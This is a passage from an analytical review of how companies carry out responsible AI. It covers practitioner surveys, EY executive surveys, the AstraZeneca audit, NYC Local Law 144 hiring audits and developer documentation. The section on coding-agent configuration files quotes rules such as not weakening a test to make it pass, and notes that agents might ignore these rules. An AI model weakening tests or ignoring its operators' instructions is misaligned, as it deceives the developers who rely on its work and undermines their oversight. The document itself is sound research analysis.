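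The true share is probably far higher than 5%. Deng and colleagues cite several surveys in which a lack of knowledge and training was often the top challenge, which would be unlikely if it affected only a few people. The counts can also be too low, since a researcher who studies how designers read a chart may never ask about budgets. But a count such as "120 of 161 papers" can't be converted into a percentage of companies.

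The counts are also a poor way to rank the obstacles. Researchers in human-computer interaction often study how people use tools, so they have more chances to see someone misread a metric than to see an executive cut a budget. They usually hear about budget cuts from the people whose budgets were cut.

### One obstacle under different names

Other reviewers have grouped similar evidence differently. Sadek, Kallina and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of responsible AI in practice*, searched two research databases and Google for discussions of the limits of responsible-AI principles. They got 466 results and found 13 limitations in the relevant ones. They kept the five that were clearly defined and appeared in at least ten sources. Ruster (2025), in *Responsible AI Practices*, identified four barriers in the academic literature.

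| Obstacle | Deng and colleagues | Sadek and colleagues | Ruster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practitioners lack knowledge | More than 120 papers | Not a separate barrier | Not a separate barrier |
| The company does not support the work | More than 120 papers | No internal advocacy or accountability | Power to act; organisational culture |
| Guidance is hard to apply | More than 100 papers | Abstract principles; lack of ways to measure success | Not a separate barrier |
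| Values conflict | No count | Selecting and reconciling values | Not a separate barrier |
| Many people each build one part | No count | Fragmented development | Modularity and the idea of a supply chain |
| People see technology as neutral | No count | Not a separate barrier | Perceived neutrality |

All three reviews list a lack of support or power inside the company as an obstacle. This agreement is useful but not independent confirmation, because the reviewers drew on some of the same interviews. For example, all three cite the study by Rakova and colleagues.

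The reviews differ most over knowledge, which leads the list in one and has no separate entry in the other two. Part of the difference comes from what the reviewers blame. If an engineer opens a toolkit with 70 metrics and can't tell which one to use, Deng and colleagues would count this as missing knowledge. Sadek and colleagues describe a similar difficulty as a fault in the principles, which leave practitioners to make moral choices they may not be trained to make. The likely remedy is a course in the first case and better guidance in the second.

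Sadek and colleagues give an example in which understanding a principle and having clear instructions for carrying it out would not help much. Meta, the owner of Facebook, had a principle called "Transparency & Control". Full control would let users avoid topics that hold their attention but leave them feeling worse, and those users might then see fewer advertisements. Meta instead offered a "Why am I seeing this?" button. A Meta engineer could have both the understanding and the instructions and still not have permission to give users full control.

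Ruster uses a framework that sorts ways of changing a system into four zones. The narrowest covers adjustments to an algorithm. The others cover technical and social processes, then rules and incentives, and finally the system's purpose. Ruster finds that the barriers occur in all four zones but that technical approaches do not reach all of them. For example, a fairness toolkit can change a model's threshold for approving loans, but not the bonus a manager gets for approving more. This is a good reason to expect limited results from software alone, though sorting barriers into zones doesn't show which barriers stop the most projects.

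Reviews can also make a finding look firmer than it was. Sadek and colleagues cite the experiment by McNamara and colleagues as showing that reading the ACM's code of ethics had "virtually no effect" on developers' decisions. They don't mention that the experiment was too small to rule out a fairly large effect.

### Signs of progress since 2023

Deng and colleagues found that studies published from about 2023 onwards describe a different workplace from earlier ones. In the studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had not thought of fairness or explainability as part of their job until a researcher asked about it, and some believed their work raised no such issues. Those who tested for fairness often did so because of a public scandal or because one colleague cared. Many had never heard of the toolkits that researchers showed them.

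Participants in later studies more often had dedicated responsible-AI jobs, such as engineer, designer or policy analyst. They described regular procedures for fairness testing and used public toolkits to audit products. Some had adapted tools such as SHAP to show the features that mattered most to their own customers or colleagues. Some companies had made checklists and internal audits mandatory. In several studies, good documentation counted towards some people's performance targets, similar to what practitioners in the 2020 checklist workshops had wanted for fairness.

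If this last change is widespread, it matters more than the growth in awareness, because it gives people a reason to do the work. But it could also encourage the box-ticking that those practitioners feared.

Some of the apparent progress may come from changes in who the studies sample. Suppose 20% of ordinary developers and 80% of responsible-AI specialists use a fairness toolkit, and neither figure changes between 2020 and 2024. In 2020 there are few specialists to recruit, so a researcher interviews only ordinary developers and finds that 20% use one. In 2024 specialists make up half of the sample, and the researcher finds that 50% use one. The growth in specialist jobs is a real change, but ordinary developers in this example are no more likely to use a toolkit than before.

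Nahar and colleagues' visits to ordinary project meetings suggest the same thing. Responsible AI hardly came up, even though the organisation already had the kind of templates and training that Deng and colleagues count as progress.

Deng and colleagues also distinguish awareness from the skills to deal with a problem (knowledge) and from how much people value responsible AI when it competes with speed or accuracy (attitudes). Their evidence of improvement is strongest for awareness. On skills, interviewers still found in 2025, as others had found in 2021 and 2022, that people who wanted to use fairness toolkits did not understand the differences between metrics. On priorities, participants in studies from 2024 and 2025 still blamed unreasonable time limits for superficial checks.

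Toolkits may be improving even if developers keep complaining about them. For example, ten out of 100 teams might try a toolkit and eight might find that it doesn't suit their product. Some years later, 60 of the teams might try a better version and 30 might find that it doesn't suit theirs. The share of users with a complaint would have fallen from 80% to 50%, but an interviewer who talked to all 100 teams would hear the complaint 30 times instead of eight. Researchers would need to know how many teams had tried the tools in each period to tell whether the tools were getting better.

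Companies have also set up ethics procedures before without changing much else. Ruster cites a 1999 study by Weaver, Treviño and Cochran of the 1,000 largest American companies. Most had adopted ethics policies and codes, which cost little, but the companies varied greatly in how far they put these into practice. Deng and colleagues cite the sociologist Lauren Edelman, who found that employers responded to anti-discrimination laws by building up personnel procedures. Courts accepted these procedures as evidence of diligence, even where the underlying practices had stayed the same. Deng and colleagues suspect that something similar may already be happening with responsible AI. Companies need the new roles and checklists to do the work at all, but companies complying only symbolically would be expected to have them too.

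### Comparing the same questions or the same people

In 2024, Oldfield and colleagues compared practitioners' views on fairness with those in a 2019 study by Kenneth Holstein and colleagues. A larger share of the 2024 respondents saw fairness as an important concern in building models. Oldfield and colleagues took this as a sign of "a general move within the practitioner community to prioritize fairness".

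However, the two groups contained different people and the studies differed in design, as Oldfield and colleagues acknowledge. If the later survey reached more people who already cared about fairness, it would show an increase even if nobody had changed their mind. Respondents in 2024 also knew better what answers were expected of a responsible professional. Greater awareness of a norm can influence behaviour, but it is a smaller change than a change in priorities.

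Emmanuelle Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They reported a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as an important issue, whatever their own experience of responsible-AI work. This is better evidence of change than two surveys of different people, because differences in who was recruited cannot explain the shift.

Other explanations for the shift remain possible. The participants were three years further into their careers, and a developer who has become a manager may hear more about ethics because managers attend the meetings where it comes up. The first interview may have made some of them pay more attention to the subject. ChatGPT also appeared between the two rounds, so their answers may reflect changes in the news as much as changes at work. And 26 people are enough to show that a shift happened for some practitioners, but too few to estimate how large it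 was across the industry.

### Which values practitioners put first

Four surveys in the review asked practitioners to compare values. Privacy came first in all of them, probably because the law already requires companies to protect it. The surveys differed on fairness and transparency. Practitioners gave these values fairly high priority in Jakesch et al. (2022) and Khan et al. (2023), but ranked them below values such as reliability, safety and accountability in Pant et al. (2024) and Olson et al. (2025).

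These findings do not reliably show whether fairness has become more or less important to practitioners. In date order, the surveys suggest it has become less important, while the comparison by Oldfield and colleagues suggests the opposite. All four teams acknowledge limits in their samples, and Deng and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in who took part and in what setting.

Both results could be true, because a survey can measure how important practitioners consider fairness or how they rank it against other concerns. If their average rating for fairness rose from 6 to 7 out of 10 while their rating for safety rose from 5 to 8, fairness would drop from first place to second even though they cared about it more.

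Jakesch and colleagues also put their questions to a representative sample of the US population and to crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. Overall, the general public prioritized transparency, accountability and privacy more than practitioners did. Practitioners were more likely to put fairness ahead of a system's performance, while the public and the crowdworkers tended to favour safety and privacy.

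The interviews about conflicting values mostly concerned disagreements between colleagues, but this finding suggests that a team could resolve those and still choose priorities that its users would not. Practitioners were readier than the public to give up some performance for fairness, so the survey does not show that they care less about people. As with the vignettes about the ACM's code, these answers may not match what people would do at work.

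People's views also depend on where they work. Pant and colleagues found that the Australian government's AI ethics principles had shaped Australian practitioners' awareness, while European practitioners often traced theirs to EU privacy law. In a 2023 study by Di Di, American technology workers worried that big data would reinforce racial and gender inequality, while Chinese workers were more hopeful that it would reduce income gaps between regions. Deng and colleagues treat the Chinese workers' view as a sign of low awareness, which seems too quick, because someone who hopes to narrow a regional income gap is also thinking about fairness and may simply be more optimistic about the technology.

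### What executives report

Surveys of executives reach more companies than interviews do and can show how many have a policy. For a 2024 article, Jacques Bughin surveyed more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe. According to Deng and colleagues, the executives broadly agreed that companies had responsible-AI policies and that the policies were hard to carry out. Companies struggled to use guidelines published by large technology firms, mainly because the guidelines did not correspond to particular stages of development. Ruster quotes Bughin's conclusion that "extensive operationalization remains rare".

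Deng and colleagues cite this survey as evidence both that practitioners have become more aware and that guidance remains too abstract. It is better evidence for the second claim, because executives can report which policies their company has and how the rollout is going, but they are a poor source on what its engineers know.

The accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) concluded from a more recent survey, in September, that companies' controls were not keeping pace with their use of AI. *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026), written by an adviser to companies on AI governance, reports that the firm questioned 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than $1 billion. Neely reports that 98% had a formal AI governance policy and 47% acknowledged that someone had bypassed governance at some point to meet a deadline. *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging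 staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026), in the trade publication *Compliance Week*, gives the same 47% figure.

If both percentages are right, at least 45% of respondents worked for a company that had a policy and had bypassed its own governance. So nearly all the companies that reported a bypass had a policy, and the lack of one was not the problem. This fits the interviews, in which people with a checklist or a review process still lost the argument when a launch was close.

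The 47% does not measure how often companies skip the process, because a company that skipped it once in 200 launches gives the same answer as one that skips it every time. If each launch had a 1% chance of skipping the process, a company with 63 launches would have a 47% chance of skipping it at least once. The figure could also be too low, because a senior manager may not know that a team skipped a review. With 202 respondents, the sampling error is about seven percentage points in either direction, even if EY chose the companies at random.

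EY has a commercial interest in the results because it sells assurance, which is an independent check of a client's records or systems. Jackson and McLain (2026) present the survey for EY in *AI governance has entered its next phase*, and McLain is deputy leader of the firm's AI assurance work in the Americas. A finding that nearly half of large companies skip their own procedures helps EY sell assurance, though that doesn't make the figures wrong.

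The same interest applies to the survey's most encouraging result. Neely reports that among organisations that put AI deployments through a formal assurance review, 92% found problems, and that the reviews then changed decisions about deployment. But a changed decision could mean anything from cancelling a product to adding a line to its instructions, and companies that pay for a review may be more willing than others to act on the findings.

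A survey of companies worth more than $1 billion does not cover start-ups. Deng and colleagues cite six studies in which start-ups had more difficulty than large firms in supporting responsible-AI work, including a 2022 paper by Bessen, Impink and Seamans on what ethical development costs AI start-ups. They cite the same paper, along with several others, as describing leaders who resist work that would cost money or delay a launch. A 2021 study by Crockett and colleagues found that people in small businesses saw the value of checking for bias but had little capacity for it while the business was struggling to survive. Small companies may therefore lack even the policy that almost every large company now has.

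### Wording and other reasons for different answers

Some alarming percentages depend on a single word in the question or the summary. EY's *Autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026) reports that 85% of technology leaders put speed to market ahead of "exhaustive" vetting. A careful manager might do the same, since no company can test everything. Insurance Business' *Widening 'AI proof gap' exposes weak governance behind board-level enthusiasm* reports that 78% of nearly 1,000 senior US business leaders lacked "full confidence" that they could pass an independent audit of their AI governance within 90 days, but that figure would include any leader who was 90% sure.

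Wording also helps explain why estimates of how many companies have an AI policy vary so much. AI, Data & Analytics Network's *Less than half of businesses have an AI governance policy* cites a survey of IT and business professionals in Europe by ISACA, a professional association, in which 31% of organisations had a "formal, comprehensive" AI policy. EY's figure was 98%, but it covered large American public companies and included any formal policy. A two-page document on chatbot use might count as formal without being comprehensive.

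An executive and a developer at the same company can give different answers and both be right, because the executive knows what the board approved and the developer knows what happened on the last project. If a company has one AI policy and 150 of its 500 developers have had to follow it on a project, a survey of executives would show that the company has a policy, while a survey of its developers would show that 30% have ever used it.

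Executives may also know less than they think about how the controls work. EY's *Companies advancing responsible AI governance linked to better business outcomes* asked senior executives to identify the right controls for five AI risks, and on average only 12% answered correctly. Chief risk officers did slightly worse, at 11%. EY decided which answers were correct, and some experts might have chosen others. Still, the result suggests that when an executive says controls are in place, this is weak evidence that they are the right ones.

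Executives may see less danger as well. EY's *AI adoption outpaces governance as risk awareness among the C-suite remains low* (2025) reports that they were on average half as worried as consumers about whether companies follow responsible-AI principles, though chief executives worried more than their senior colleagues. In the same survey of 975 leaders, 72% said that their organisations had built AI into most or all of their initiatives, but only a third of the companies had the protocols to meet every part of EY's own framework.

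Executives and developers also have different reasons to give skewed answers. An executive who admits to having no policy is admitting to a failure in their own job, while a developer who volunteers for an interview about ethics may have done so because of a bad experience. Executives therefore probably make companies look better organised than they are, and volunteers probably make them look worse.

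Researchers could learn more by asking both groups about the same events, which none of the surveys described here did. For a company's last five AI launches, researchers might separately ask an executive, a product manager and a developer whether a review took place and what it changed. If the executive recalled five reviews and the developer recalled two, the researchers could look for the paperwork on the other three.

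### Old findings and new systems

Most of the 161 studies concern systems that predict or classify, such as a model that shortlists job applicants. Deng and colleagues say it is unclear how far the findings apply to generative AI. Some of the progress since 2023 may not carry over, because the usual fairness metrics suit chatbots poorly. In several studies from 2023 and 2024, designers and policy staff found generative systems harder to understand and assess than predictive or classification systems.

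Company rules have a similar lag. Neely reports that 91% of respondents to EY's September survey were testing or using AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, and that roughly half of these had not updated their governance to cover agents. So about 45% of respondents were testing or using agents under rules that did not specifically address them, even though nearly all had a formal policy.

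The review includes little about the companies that develop the most advanced models. Deng and colleagues call for research inside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, where the speed of development and the stakes may create different pressures from those at older technology companies. They also recommend following teams for long periods instead of interviewing people once.

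## What records of audits and documentation show

Audit reports, notices to job applicants and project files can show what companies did, not just what people say about them in surveys and interviews. But a company usually chooses which records to keep and publish, so a missing record can have several explanations.

### The stages of an internal audit

An internal audit can catch a harm in time to prevent it. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) set out a procedure for a company's own audit team to follow before a product's release. The researchers, most of whom worked at Google, borrowed methods from aviation, medicine and finance. They illustrated the procedure with two imaginary products: a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles, and a program that screens reports of possible child abuse.

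| Stage | What the auditors do | What they might find in the photo booth |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Compare the product's purpose and likely effects with the company's principles | The worst outcome seems to be an excluded or dissatisfied customer |
| Mapping | Identify and interview the people involved, and start a list of possible failures | The booth may not recognise the expressions of some autistic people, or of people with other customs about smiling |
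| Artifact collection | Check that the team has written datasheets, model cards and other documents | Only about a fifth of the faces in the training data belong to people over 45 |
| Testing | Try to make the system fail, and rate each risk by likelihood and severity | The booth works less well for some groups, and its use of face data threatens privacy |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and agree on a plan with the engineers | The team should add more varied photographs and ask customers' permission |

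Auditors use a list of possible failures, a method from safety engineering, to decide what to test first, then update the list with the results. In a program that screens for child abuse, a false alarm could separate a family, and a missed case could leave a child injured or dead. An error rate that is tolerable in a photo booth might therefore be a reason to cancel the screening program.

Raji and colleagues give internal auditors considerable access but little formal power. The auditors can examine training data and unfinished models, which outsiders seldom see, and can sometimes make a product team write missing documents. They present their findings to the product team and company leaders, who can use them in deciding whether to release the system. The procedure gives them no veto, so leaders could read an accurate report and launch anyway, as the vice-president did in the payments example.

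The procedure also leaves some hard decisions to the company, including which systems to audit and how large a gap between groups is acceptable. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the company they inspect, and warn against audits that merely manage its reputation. The two products they audit are imaginary, so the paper explains how an audit could change a release but is not evidence that one has.

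### Fourteen weeks at AstraZeneca

*Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2022) describes an audit at the drug company AstraZeneca. The company published ethics principles for AI in November 2020. A year later, it hired an outside firm to assess how far its business areas had adopted them. Over 12 months, the researchers joined weekly meetings, read working documents and interviewed 18 people.

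The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for one full-time employee. The auditors reviewed the company's overall procedures and looked at selected projects in more depth. They interviewed decision-makers and read sample documents, but did not examine source code, datasets or the output of any model. The focus on paperwork surprised one employee, who said, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?"

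Mökander and Floridi defend auditing a company's procedures rather than its code. A company will more readily show outsiders its procedures, and better procedures can improve systems it has not yet built. But auditors who see only procedures can miss faults in a product. For example, they could confirm that a team had a plan to test a diagnostic model on men and women, but they would have to run the model to learn whether the team's test had missed a problem.

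The auditors also relied on AstraZeneca's business areas to identify and select projects for closer review, because the company had no complete inventory of its AI systems. It lacked one partly because employees disagreed about what counted as AI. The company gave them examples instead of a definition. Its rules covered an automated test that helped assign patients to groups in a clinical trial, but not an ordinary statistical test.

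The choice of projects can determine what an audit finds. Suppose a company has 200 AI projects and 20 of them have a serious fault. Auditors who pick 10 projects at random have about a 66% chance of including at least one faulty project. If managers offer only projects they are proud of, the chance could be close to zero, even if everyone answers the auditors' questions honestly.

Systems from outside suppliers were even harder to assess. One employee tried to get the data behind a partner's system and failed. Mökander and Floridi warn that if a company applies stricter rules to its own systems than to those it buys, it may send its riskier projects to suppliers.

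AstraZeneca did change some of its procedures. As the audit approached, managers talked to their teams about the principles, and business areas developed ways to show that they followed them. The deadline seems to have prompted work that the principles alone had not. Some employees worried that preparing for the audit was distracting from its purpose. Even during the audit, parts of the company did not know about the document that turned the principles into more specific requirements.

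The case is good evidence that an audit can change an organisation's procedures. The researchers did not measure whether any AI system behaved differently afterwards, so the case does not show whether patients or employees benefited. The article discloses that AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral research and that this could have created pressure to report favourable results.

### New York City's required audits

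AstraZeneca's audit was voluntary, but New York City requires some employers to have one under Local Law 144, which it passed in 2021 and began to enforce in July 2023. The law was the first to require independent bias audits of commercial AI systems, and it covers automated tools that substantially help an employer decide whom to hire or promote. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), employers must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the latest results on their website, and tell candidates about the tool. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

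The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which compares selection rates as the four-fifths rule does, for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. If a tool scores candidates, the auditor can instead compare the share of each group that scores above the median. The audit does not have to cover age or disability.

This second measure can conceal a large gap among the people who get interviews. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and 520 men and 480 women score above the median. The audit would correctly report an impact ratio of 480 ÷ 520, or 0.92. But suppose the employer interviews only the top 100 candidates, rather than everyone above the median, and 70 of them are men. The impact ratio for interviews is then 30 ÷ 70, or 0.43.

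The law sets no minimum ratio and does not stop an employer from continuing to use a tool with a poor result. The city relied on publicity instead. Applicants would learn about the tools and could avoid unfair ones, which would give employers a reason to buy better software and vendors a reason to build it.

Employers also have much freedom to decide whether the law applies to them. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose one employer gives the score 40% of the weight and an interview and a work sample 30% each. The law covers that employer's tool. A second employer buys the same software but gives the score 33%, the interview 34% and the work sample 33%. That employer needs no audit, although its applicants may face much the same bias.

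The law places its duties on employers, but most employers lease their tools from vendors, who hold the training data and control the model. The city has little authority over vendors based elsewhere. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to an algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### A search for 391 employers' audits

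For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for the required information as a job applicant might. In October and November 2023, the students searched each employer's website and its profiles on two job sites for up to 30 minutes.

| Employers | Number checked | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With openings in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
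| Without openings there at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both. These figures do not mean that 95% of the employers broke the law. Some may not have used a hiring tool, or may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. Others may have been waiting for an auditor, or may have emailed their notices to candidates, which the law allows. Some postings were hard to find. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because the public cannot tell whether an employer with no posting has broken the law.

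The researchers also wrote to the employers and received 26 replies. Twenty-three employers said the law did not apply to them, two supplied audits, and one said that, to comply, it had stopped using its tools for New York jobs. This changed its practice but may not have made hiring fairer. The people who replaced the software could have been more or less biased than it was, and the law does not require an audit of their decisions.

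The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the results might differ for shops, restaurants or warehouses. The search was also done only a few months after enforcement began. It is still useful evidence of what an applicant could find. Students trained for the task often found nothing after clicking through 17 to 19 pages, and an ordinary applicant would probably have given up sooner.

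### Why the published results look good

The 18 postings contained 13 different audit reports, because some employers posted the same report as their vendor. Of the 386 impact ratios in these reports, only nine were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. Taken at face value, this suggests that hiring software rarely fails the rule.

Auditors gave a very different account. *Auditing Work* (2024), by Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, draws on interviews held between July and December 2023 with 16 people involved in the audits. Wright and colleagues report that people in the industry said in those interviews that many tools, and possibly most, had ratios below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The Cornell researchers also knew of one employer that had removed an audit with ratios below 0.8 from its website, but they could not establish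 why.

Selective publication could produce such a favourable record. Suppose 100 employers have their tools audited, and 50 of the tools fall below the 0.8 threshold. If 25 employers with good results publish them but only one with bad results does, 25 of the 26 public audits (96%) look good. A reader would conclude that nearly every tool meets the threshold, when only half do.

Employers can also omit groups that make up less than 2% of the data, to avoid misleading results from small samples. But in an audit of 10,000 applicants, an employer could leave out a group of 150, which is large enough to reveal a gap between selection rates of 60% and 30%. The published audits omitted a fifth of their impact ratios for this reason, and most of the omitted ratios were for indigenous groups.

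Groves and colleagues conclude that the law failed to create an effective auditing system. They found that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a hiring tool so much that most companies considered themselves exempt. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors, and disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The interviews took place in the law's first six months, so some of these difficulties could have eased with practice. But more experienced auditors would not fix the narrow definition or the lack of a minimum ratio, because both come from the rules themselves.

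The city keeps no central collection of audits, which makes it hard to follow a tool's results from year to year. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) compiled their own collection of the published documents to analyse. Even a full collection of published audits would leave out those that employers kept private.

### Enforcement up to late 2026

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. In the law's first months, enforcement depended on complaints, and Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints. Applicants who see no notice have little reason to complain, because they usually do not know whether the employer used a tool or how much weight it gave the tool's score.

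A December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, found the department's enforcement "ineffective", according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* reports that the department had identified one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 instances of possible non-compliance in the same group. This suggests that the department missed violations that a closer inspection could have found, although the 17 instances were only potential violations and one company could account for several of them.

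The department committed to more proactive enforcement after the review, and it has since gained money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026) describes a more aggressive agency under commissioner Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The department has set up a research and analytics division, and its priorities include algorithmic decisions. WilmerHale advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools, a sensible first step for any employer unsure whether it needs an audit. But most of the initiatives the firm describes concern prices, subscriptions and customer service. The department's added capacity makes action on hiring tools more likely, but it doesn't show that employers have changed them.

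### What developers write down

Most documentation is voluntary, so it shows what developers choose to record. *Ethics by Configuration* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study, by some of the same researchers, of model cards and similar files on GitHub and Hugging Face. Developers had described risky behaviour, ruled out certain uses and suggested ways to reduce harm, but the suggestions were often too vague to act on. For example, a model card might warn against using a model for hiring without telling an employer how to check whether it is biased.

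The newer study examines instructions for coding agents, which are AI systems that write and change software. Developers can put instructions for an agent, such as "ask before deleting anything", in a project's configuration files. These instructions are unusual among ethics documents because they go directly to the system doing the work. In August 2026, the researchers collected 40,079 of these files in English from 8,893 public GitHub projects. They used two language models to find passages that matched Australia's eight AI ethics principles, and checked samples by hand.

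| Principle | Share of files | Typical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 20.6% | Get a person's approval before making a change |
| Transparency | 16.0% | Explain changes and admit what remains untested |
| Privacy and security | 15.1% | Keep passwords out of shared code |
| Reliability and safety | 14.4% | Do not weaken a test to make it pass |
| Fairness | 5.6% | Make the software work with a screen reader |
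| Contestability | 1.2% | Let people reject or undo the agent's decisions |
| Human-centred values | 1.2% | Offer choices instead of steering the user |
| Wellbeing | 0.6% | Limit the burden on volunteers who review the code |

Overall, 39.4% of the files contained at least one such passage. The researchers counted any instruction that matched a principle, whether or not the programmer was thinking about ethics. A programmer who protects passwords, for example, may only be following ordinary good practice. Still, the result suggests that developers readily write down principles that translate into concrete tasks and help their own project.

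The researchers closely read 93 of the fairness files, all of which concerned matters such as accessibility and translation. None addressed discrimination or bias, though with a random sample of that size, up to about 3% of all the fairness files could still do so. Many of these projects probably make no decisions about people, so their developers may have had no reason to mention discrimination. Even so, the finding suggests that the word "fairness" in a company's files is not good evidence that anyone has compared results across groups.

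The instructions also mostly protected people close to the code. In the samples the researchers read, 57% mentioned developers, maintainers or the project's community, while only 20% mentioned end users or society. Among 95 accountability files, 57 had instructions for the agent to get approval before acting, but only 15 called for a person to review the result. Someone who approves a change in advance may not notice if the agent carries it out badly.

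Gao and colleagues did not test whether agents obeyed the instructions. A project can enforce some rules with software, such as a setting that blocks access to a file of passwords. But only 1.4% of the files with ethics-related content were settings or other structured files. Nearly all the instructions were ordinary text, which an agent might ignore, much as a developer might ignore a checklist that no manager enforces.

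### Why outside experts doubt the documents

Regulators and campaigners increasingly rely on documents that companies designed for their own teams. In *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?* (2024), Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova asked 19 legal and civil-society experts how useful these documents were. Each expert chose an example to examine, such as Google's model card for face detection or Microsoft's transparency note for software that classifies the emotional tone of text.

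The experts valued the documents but had four main concerns:

- **Users came second.** The documents contained technical measures such as accuracy, but less about how someone might use the system to cause harm. One expert said of surveillance, "A more accurate Big Brother isn't safer or better."
- **Companies could choose what to show.** They had more reason to publish a document about a well-tested, low-risk model than about one that needed outside criticism.
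- **Disclosure could replace action.** One expert thought that a product's limitations were so serious that describing them was not enough to justify selling it.
- **Companies could shift responsibility to users.** A warning to use the product carefully might protect the company more than the people affected.

The second concern closely matches what happened in New York, where the published audits were much more favorable than auditors' accounts of the tools they had seen. The experts pointed to legal liability as one cause. A company that writes down a possible harm creates evidence that it knew about the harm, so its lawyers may prefer a vague document or none, even if its developers want to be candid.

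Experts also wanted information that engineers might not think to include, such as who decided that the problem needed an AI system, what the company rewarded with promotion, and how much it paid the people who labelled the data. These details would help an outsider judge why a company made a choice. In Boyd's small experiment, datasheets sometimes led developers to notice a problem, but the outside experts needed to know whether anyone had acted on it.

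The study measured opinions, not the documents' effects. The researchers worked at Microsoft at the time, and some people refused to take part because a technology company was paying for the research. The sample may therefore have left out some of the strongest critics.

### The tools that auditors lack

Far more tools exist for documenting and measuring AI systems than for holding companies to account. For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues collected 390 AI audit tools and interviewed 35 practitioners at 24 organisations. More than 180 tools helped people set or manage standards, and more than 110 measured a system's performance. Only about a dozen helped people campaign for changes after an audit, and two helped auditors communicate their results.

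Auditors outside companies struggled most to get data. One at a civil-society group said, "I wish I had something to force people to give me their data." Some companies offered controlled access to their systems but first asked what the audit was for, which could give them time to prepare. Others raised the price of access. Journalists sometimes wrote programs to collect a website's public output instead, which didn't require the company's permission, but the programs often broke.

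Users can also help to find harms that experts miss, but companies have to interpret their reports carefully. Deng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, worked with 12 practitioners at nine companies who had tried this. They warned that a majority vote can hide the bias an audit is looking for. Suppose a chatbot gives an answer that insults a group making up 50 of its 1,000 users. If 40 of those 50 report the answer, along with 20 of the other 950, only 6% of all users have objected. A company that waits for a majority would leave the answer unchanged, although 80% of the insulted group had reported it.

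Better tools would make such problems easier to find and prove, but auditors would still need someone to act on their findings. Ojewale and colleagues note that early outside audits of face recognition and criminal-risk software led to public campaigns and, in some cases, to changes in the systems. Those auditors could publish what they found, whereas an employer in New York can pay for an audit and keep it private.

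### Whether enforcement would change practice

Stricter enforcement in New York would probably produce more audits and notices. Whether it produced fairer tools would depend on the cheapest way for employers to comply.

Suppose an audit finds that a hiring tool has an impact ratio of 0.6. The employer's lawyers estimate that publishing the result would raise the chance of losing a $5 million discrimination case from 1% to 10%, which adds an expected cost of $450,000. If the employer hides the audit for a year, the largest fine for one continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 in total.

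| Chance of being fined | Expected fine for hiding the audit | Expected cost of publishing it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $27,375 | $450,000 |
| 50% | $273,750 | $450,000 |
| 90% | $492,750 | $450,000 |

On these figures, hiding the audit is cheaper unless the chance of a fine exceeds 82%. The law does not specify whether each applicant or job advertisement counts as a separate violation. If each one does, the fines could be much larger and the employer would have a stronger reason to publish. But the employer could also avoid the audit requirement by giving the score slightly less weight than the interview, and keep using the same biased score.

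This would be an especially easy form of symbolic compliance, because the employer would rewrite its procedure without changing the software. To prevent it, Wright and colleagues recommend defining the law's scope by what a tool does, regardless of how much weight an employer claims to give it. They also suggest a shared public collection of audits and a minimum impact ratio. If the minimum were above 0.6, an employer whose tool scored 0.6 would have to improve or abandon it, and publishing the result would no longer be enough.

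A minimum ratio would tempt teams to meet it by adding people from the disadvantaged group at random, so an inspector would need to check how the employer had reached the target and whether the people it selected could do the job. That takes more time and expertise than checking a website for a document, but it is much closer to the purpose of the law.

The EU AI Act puts more weight on what happens before release. According to Kawakami and colleagues, it requires an impact assessment before a high-risk system enters the market. Mökander and Floridi noted in 2022 that, under the draft law, some high-risk systems would also need an outside assessment, but most AI systems would not count as high-risk. A company whose product was near the boundary would then have a reason to argue that it was low-risk, much as New York employers can argue that a score has little influence.

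Cost could also push companies towards paperwork. The European Commission estimated that certification under the draft would cost about €17,000 to €23,000 for an average system, or 10% to 14% of its development cost, and critics thought this too low. A company that spends its whole compliance budget on certification may have no money left to fix the problems found in the assessment. Regulators could discourage this by asking what the company changed after its last assessment, then testing a few of those changes in the product.
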